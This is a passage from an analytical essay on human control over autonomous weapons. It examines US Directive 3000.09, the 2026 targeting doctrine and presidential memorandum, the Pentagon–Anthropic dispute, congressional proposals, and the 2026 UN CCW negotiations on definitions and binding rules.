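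This is a better answer to Heller's comparison with older weapons than to his point about saving lives. He could also reply that the person who launches an autonomous weapon understands killing too. But Schwarz and Renic do not think programming a weapon in advance is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. If they are right, human approval may not protect dignity either. They cite a report about Project Maven in which people could approve as many as 80 targets an hour.

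Heller's comparisons also prove less than he wants. Many people think signature strikes are wrong, and they can consistently object to both those strikes and autonomous weapons. His comparisons do show that the objection is about how people kill at a distance in general, and that autonomy makes an existing problem worse. The objection hardly applies to a naval gun that shoots at missiles, since the target is not a person. It is strongest against weapons designed to find and attack people, which are also the ones that have to recognise a surrender.

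## What do national rules require of the human?

The United States does not forbid weapons that find and attack people by themselves. Its main policy, Directive 3000.09, sets out who must approve such weapons and what their design must allow users to do. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the new version was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

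### What counts as an appropriate level of judgment

Designers must build each weapon so that its users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines terms as plain as "operator", but not "appropriate". The phrase also refers to the use of force in general, not to each target. An officer who studies an area and then sends a radar-hunting munition over it for two hours has exercised judgment over the use of force, although nobody yet knows which radar it will hit.

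The more concrete requirements mostly concern what happens before an attack. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, training that covers the weapon's limits, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must either get further input from an operator, which is impossible for a drone without a radio, or break off the attack.

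The directive does not require a human in the loop. It sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which would be unnecessary if a person had to select every target.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before troops receive it for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

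The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, some supervised defensive weapons, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) against equipment. Applied to familiar cases, the rules work out roughly like this:

| Weapon | Senior approval needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets its operator has chosen | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with a second, autonomous setting | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
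| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles | No | It defends people against objects |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Munition that searches a large area for radars | Yes | It goes beyond local defence |

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense, since a supervised gun on a ship has little time to act and few things to hit by mistake. But a new system like Patriot would probably be exempt too, and Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and legal review.

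A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. If officials approved the imaginary launcher-hunting drone for deserts, the army could not retrain it for towns and use it there without a new review. A regional commander also needs specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption. However, the armed services submit their own weapons for review, so the people who want a weapon are the first to judge whether it needs a review. The department asks them to document any decision that a weapon is exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the whole procedure in cases of "urgent military need".

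Much therefore depends on the definitions. If lawyers classed an American drone like the one at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station as semi-autonomous, it would need no senior approval. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. Cases like this drone would be a good place to start the update.

Outsiders can't check how officials have applied the directive. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

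### Is a flexible standard good enough?

Human Rights Watch complained in 2013 that the first version of the directive used ambiguous terms and let senior officials waive its requirements. Both complaints also apply to the 2023 version. Campaigners want meaningful human control, but an officer could meet the directive's requirement for "appropriate" judgment while knowing far less about an attack than meaningful control requires.

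The American government has a point when it says that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. A ship's crew with seven seconds to stop an incoming missile cannot deliberate, while staff who spend several days planning a strike on a building can and should. A single rule for both would either leave the ship undefended or be much too lax for the strike.

This justifies requiring different levels of judgment for different weapons, but not leaving all the levels unstated. The Pentagon could publish what it considers appropriate for, say, a munition that searches for vehicles to attack near a town, without revealing how the munition works. At present, the reviewing officials decide in private what counts as "appropriate".

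In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published some evidence of how closely Pentagon staff follow softer guidance. It had surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

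Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding, but the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy. Weapons that go through senior review must also have a monitoring regime before troops receive them.

### When "AI initiates actions"

In April 2026 the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, the procedure its forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the public knows its contents from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

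"Initiates" here means "starts." None of the reported passages permits a machine to choose the aim of an operation, or describes a machine that works out what its commander would want once the orders no longer fit.

The doctrine is less clear about what the AI would start. Targeting involves many actions short of an attack, such as turning a camera towards a road or adding a building to a list. If software spots a missile launcher, proposes a strike and waits for an officer to approve it, the AI has initiated an action but the officer is still in the loop. If the software launches the strike while the officer watches, the officer is on the loop. The doctrine's wording fits both cases. It probably refers to attacks as well, since it also describes a possible need for "completely autonomous systems".

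A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The doctrine does not contradict this outright, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future. But the official did not say which decisions are critical. If firing at an incoming missile is one of them, "always" is hard to reconcile with Phalanx in automatic mode, where the crew does not approve individual shots. The official may have meant the decision to switch the gun on, or may not have been thinking of older weapons. A press statement does not bind commanders, and the directive still lets officials approve a weapon with nobody in the loop.

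### The 90-day deadline

The doctrine acknowledged that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It called for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but did not supply them. President Trump's order of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), might have produced some. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that.

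The deadline was 3 September. There was no public sign of a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version apparently still applies. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new guidance may exist but be secret.

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons, but the memorandum only hints at the direction. The updated directive should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the wider policy is to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to supervising a weapon than to approving its targets. The memorandum does not require a person to approve each attack. This makes a looser directive more likely than a stricter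 one, though the Pentagon could also keep the old standard and change only the procedure.

### Anthropic's refusal

The same memorandum took a position in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not agree to two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

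Anthropic objected to the weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. According to Bloomberg, the company also insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. Directive 3000.09 has never required a human to make that decision.

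The government explains its reasons most fully in the memorandum. It argues that soldiers should not depend on a system that a company can disable, alter or stop them from using, and that responsibility for military decisions should run through the chain of command to elected leaders. On this view, military testers and the officials who review a weapon should decide whether it is reliable enough, rather than a supplier through its terms of use.

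Both sides have a reasonable case, and they are partly answering different questions. Anthropic's concern was whether the technology works, while the government's was who gets to decide that. A company knows a lot about how its model fails, so the Pentagon's reviewers would be foolish to ignore its warning. But a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon can buy a model from someone else. The dispute was also about a future use. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, inside an autonomous weapon.

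The memorandum makes Anthropic's position hard to maintain. It orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. It does not name Anthropic, and later that month Bloomberg still described the company as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks.

### What Congress might write into law

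A directive is the Pentagon's own policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of the directive into law as part of the annual defence bill for 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added detail. A weapon would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe that enables manual control, and keep records of how it selected its targets.

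Read literally, these rules would require at least a human on the loop. The drone that Ukraine tested in Crimea had no radio link to a pilot, so it could hardly meet them. But if "supervision" could include limits that a person set before launch, the change would be much smaller than it looks.

The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. It proposed a central record of failures and near misses, which could help reviewers with errors like those of 2003. It would also flatly ban letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work against a realistic enemy, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

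The House committee's version addresses a different gap. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to software that isn't a weapon, so it does not cover a system like Maven, even though Maven can propose a thousand targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. After Minab, this extension may matter more than any rule about the last seconds before an attack.

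Neither version had become law by early December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and the war with Iran. The autonomy rules seem less controversial, since the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted a text that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. If the bill fails, Reed will be well placed to try again. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists him as next in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control in January 2027.

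### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would have some of the powers of a separate armed service and would speed up the adoption of robotic and autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained an internal memo of 30 November that set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations.

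A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, and support looks shaky. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that the start-up money was to come from a budget bill whose passage was in doubt. By December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in the annual defence bill as tenuous too. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

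The command's mission implies less change in human control than its name does. The memo describes the mission as building and sustaining cheap "unmanned" capabilities in large numbers, including drones that people fly by remote control. Creating the command would not change who has to approve an autonomous weapon, but it could affect how many weapons reach the reviewers and how hard the military presses for a quick answer, because the organisation buying the drones would also be preparing to fight with them.

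### Britain, Israel and Ukraine

Britain's defence ministry uses a standard much like the American one. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It is more open than the American directive about what may count, because it accepts either real-time supervision or limits that people set on how the weapon operates. An operator who set a Harpy's search area and radio frequencies but did not supervise it after launch might satisfy the policy, if the area was empty enough.

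The Israeli army's formula, that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, is worded more strongly. But with the Israeli-made Harpy, the last human decision may be the launch, hours before the attack. The formula can cover that case only if launching counts as the final decision, and even then it gives very little guidance on how much a commander should know beforehand.

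Ukraine's defence ministry goes furthest of the three, with an assurance that a human operator makes the final decision. Taken literally, that would require a human in the loop for every attack. But the assurance describes practice and is not a published rule with named officials who must approve exceptions, such as the test strikes in Crimea.

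## What have the United Nations talks settled?

Under national formulas such as "appropriate levels of human judgment," each government judges its own weapons. No treaty yet sets common rules for autonomous weapons, although governments have been discussing the idea in Geneva since 2014. By December 2026 they had agreed on roughly what such a weapon is and that people must exercise judgment and control over its use, but not on whether new rules should be binding.

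### How one state can stop a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. In 2013 its members decided to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, under which humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and do not ban any weapon.

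The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. In 2021 most members wanted to negotiate new law. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The members settled for ten more days of discussion the following year. On the opening day of a conference in November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda because it wanted observers to speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, but the session had to adjourn, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

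Governments could negotiate elsewhere and decide by majority, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have never joined either treaty. Many governments tolerate the CCW's voting rule mainly because all the major military powers belong to the convention.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon?

In 2023 the members gave the expert group three years to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The group worked from a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026.

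The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. On the last day of the talks in September, the chair put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he stressed the words "is capable of". On this reading, neither what a weapon was designed for nor its main function matters, so the imaginary drone with three settings is a lethal autonomous weapon even when its switch is at "in the loop".

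Delegates spent a good part of the previous decade arguing over the word "lethal". *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among the governments that insisted on it, while others objected that humanitarian law does not sort weapons by whether they kill. The group kept the word but added that a weapon still counts if people use it only to destroy objects, so a ship's gun that fires at missiles is included.

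### Why it does not matter who set the target parameters

In September 2025 the draft referred only to weapons that "select and engage" targets, and some governments wanted to add "identify". Some of them meant recognising an object that fits a target profile, while others meant drawing up the profile. Varella reports that the Red Cross worried about the second meaning, because a weapon might then count as autonomous only if it could draw up its own target profile. Few weapons can do that, so the definition would have left most of them out.

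That would have turned the argument from limited initiative into an exemption. One step in that argument is that a weapon can attack only what fits limits it did not set. A government that accepted the narrow meaning of "identify" could then have said that the Harpy is not autonomous, because people chose the radio frequencies it looks for.

The December 2025 draft included "identify", but added that a human operator setting the parameters of the target "does not exclude the system from the characterization". The definition would therefore cover the Harpy even if Israel went on saying that humans always decide. The draft also places legal obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines".

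The September text kept the line and added an exception. The definition does not cover a weapon if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a specific target or specific group of targets. The chair's example was a particular formation that they have identified. The definition still covers the weapon if they give it only a category and it determines which objects in that category to attack. This distinction is very close to the American one between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

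The exception fits poorly with the words "is capable of", because it depends on what people knew when they fired, not on what the weapon can do. That gives a government some room to call a vaguely known group "specific".

Several governments saw the problem, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate. Ireland called the exception a loophole, because an operator's assessment gets worse the longer and farther the weapon travels. Brazil wanted to tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets", so that a person would have to choose every member. The chair kept the second wording. His recorded explanation partly meets Bangladesh's concern, since it requires people to have determined the group themselves, but it sets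 no limit on how long ago they did so.

### What the report asks of people, and what the group cut

The final report requires control and human judgment to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, as the chair explained at a meeting a week later (transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). At the same meeting, Italy said people exercise control "directly or indirectly". The report's requirement does not mean that someone has to approve the attack or watch it happen.

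Before the group adopted the report, Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, stated for the record that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. This reading is probably right, even though Turkey has an interest in it. The December 2025 draft listed limits on duration, area, types of target and number of attacks among the ways to exercise control, and people can set all of these limits before launch.

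"Indirectly" sets no obvious minimum for human control. It covers an operator who watches a small area for ten minutes before sending in a munition, as well as one who picks a frequency range and sends a Harpy off for nine hours. The report does not appear to specify whether either operator has exercised enough control. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on applying judgment and control.

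Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The group removed references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations, along with the terms "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". It also narrowed the text from international law in general to humanitarian law.

Losing predictability matters most for weapons with the human out of the loop, because people can control them only before launch and so need to know what they are likely to do afterwards. The group kept a requirement about understanding the weapon's effects but weakened it. According to a second United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that understanding is hard to ensure, so the text would require only that the effects *can* be understood. Engineers could have explained Patriot's broad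 criteria in 2003, but that did not help the crew that shot down the Tornado.

The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, although no state had vetoed it. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" would weaken duties that states already have. He found no wording that avoided both problems, and suggested that later negotiations might return to the paragraph.

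The adopted report also lacks a specific safeguard against weapons that change themselves. The December 2025 draft would have had states ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use. After the group adopted the report, France listed limits on such modifications among the missing elements, along with legal reviews of modified weapons. A drone that taught itself to attack fuel lorries might still break the general rules on indiscriminate attacks. The specific safeguard seems to have been removed in the last hours before adoption, since Turkey was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters that afternoon.

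Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still joined the consensus, as did Switzerland, which had wanted more. The American delegation praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgment. Both camps could support the report partly because it left out what they disagreed about.

### The rival proposals

The Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control, and weapons aimed at people. For the second ban, ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit developing or using a weapon that is triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The Red Cross argues that such weapons would endanger civilians and soldiers who surrender, and expects that they would spread to police forces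 and criminals.

It would restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Otherwise, in its example, a weapon could strike a bus that carried troops for a while but has since gone back to civilian use.

The restriction has a military disadvantage. An army that moved its soldiers in ordinary vans would be safe from autonomous weapons, and jamming might stop the piloted weapons that could still attack it. A ban on weapons aimed at people would also be hard to verify, because engineers could retrain a drone that recognises vehicles to recognise soldiers without changing its appearance. Neither problem seems to outweigh the case for the bans. The restriction would at least settle some arguments, because an attacker could claim that a petrol station like the one in Zaporizhzhia supplied army lorries, but not that it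 was military by nature.

Campaigners want binding law quickly. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked in November for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The protocol would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed starting such negotiations.

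Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It told the September meeting that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The United States also opposes binding rules, but it proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding instrument, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. It also wants governments to clarify how existing law applies and to share information about their practices. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology.

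Russia is right that existing law already applies to these weapons, but that law mostly works by judging particular attacks, and outsiders rarely learn what an operator knew or what the weapon's false-alarm rate was. A ban on a type of weapon, or a limit on how long a weapon may search for targets, would be easier to apply before anyone is killed. The countries building these weapons would have to accept such a rule, and so far the most important of them have not.

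Three familiar weapons show where the proposals part:

| Proposal | Radar-hunting munition (Harpy) | Ship's defensive gun (Phalanx) | Drone that targets people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's report, 2026 | Covered, and allowed if its use is lawful | Covered, and allowed if its use is lawful | Covered, and allowed if its use is lawful |
| Red Cross | Allowed against military radars, if its effects are predictable | Allowed against missiles | Banned |
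| Campaigners' treaty | Probably restricted, perhaps banned without enough human control | Probably allowed with controls | Probably banned |
| Russia and the United States | No new binding rule | No new binding rule | No new binding rule |
| Turkey | Limits set before launch can be enough | Constant direct control not required | Constant direct control not required |

Hardly anyone is trying to remove Phalanx from warships. Whether the Harpy would be allowed is less certain. Its targets, air-defence radars, are military by nature, but a nine-hour flight over inhabited country could fail the Red Cross test of predictable effects, while a flight over a naval battle might pass. The proposals differ most on the drone that targets people. The Red Cross would ban it even if it performed well in tests, while Russia would let its owner decide how to control it.

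### 163 votes to 5

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Nine countries abstained, including Iran, Saudi Arabia and China. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. A French researcher quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* regards that position as deliberately ambiguous.

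Earlier resolutions drew similar support but called for less. The full Assembly voted 152 to 4 in 2023 for a report by the secretary-general, and 166 to 3 in 2024 for informal consultations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Keeping nearly all those votes for a call to negotiate is a real advance.

Fewer states had said they supported treaty negotiations in Geneva than the 163 that voted yes in the committee. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, 70 of them members of the convention. A year earlier, only 42 states had joined a similar statement. The 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 members, but the convention decides by consensus, and the committee's vote doesn't bind it.

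### Two more years

The convention's members met for their five-yearly Review Conference from 16 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked them to move towards a binding instrument with clear prohibitions. In the early hours of 21 November, the members agreed that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend what legal form it should take. A binding protocol is one possibility, according to Anews.

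Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference's president said the members chose "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, though other accounts give the word as "elaborate". The wording matters because diplomats who negotiate an instrument are expected to finish with something states can adopt, whereas a group can develop a text for years without anyone having to accept it.

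Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. She pointed out that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said governments were putting off the problem, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Brazil was one of the seven countries that had asked for negotiations, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

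The critics have the stronger case, but they overstate it. In 2021 the members agreed only to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. They now have an agreed definition, a text to work from and a task that is supposed to produce an instrument. The timetable is also closer to the one year that campaigners wanted than to the five years that the United States wanted. However, the members only postponed the decision on the question that divided the conference. If the group recommends a binding protocol in 2028, the members will again have to decide by consensus, and either Russia or the United States could block it alone.
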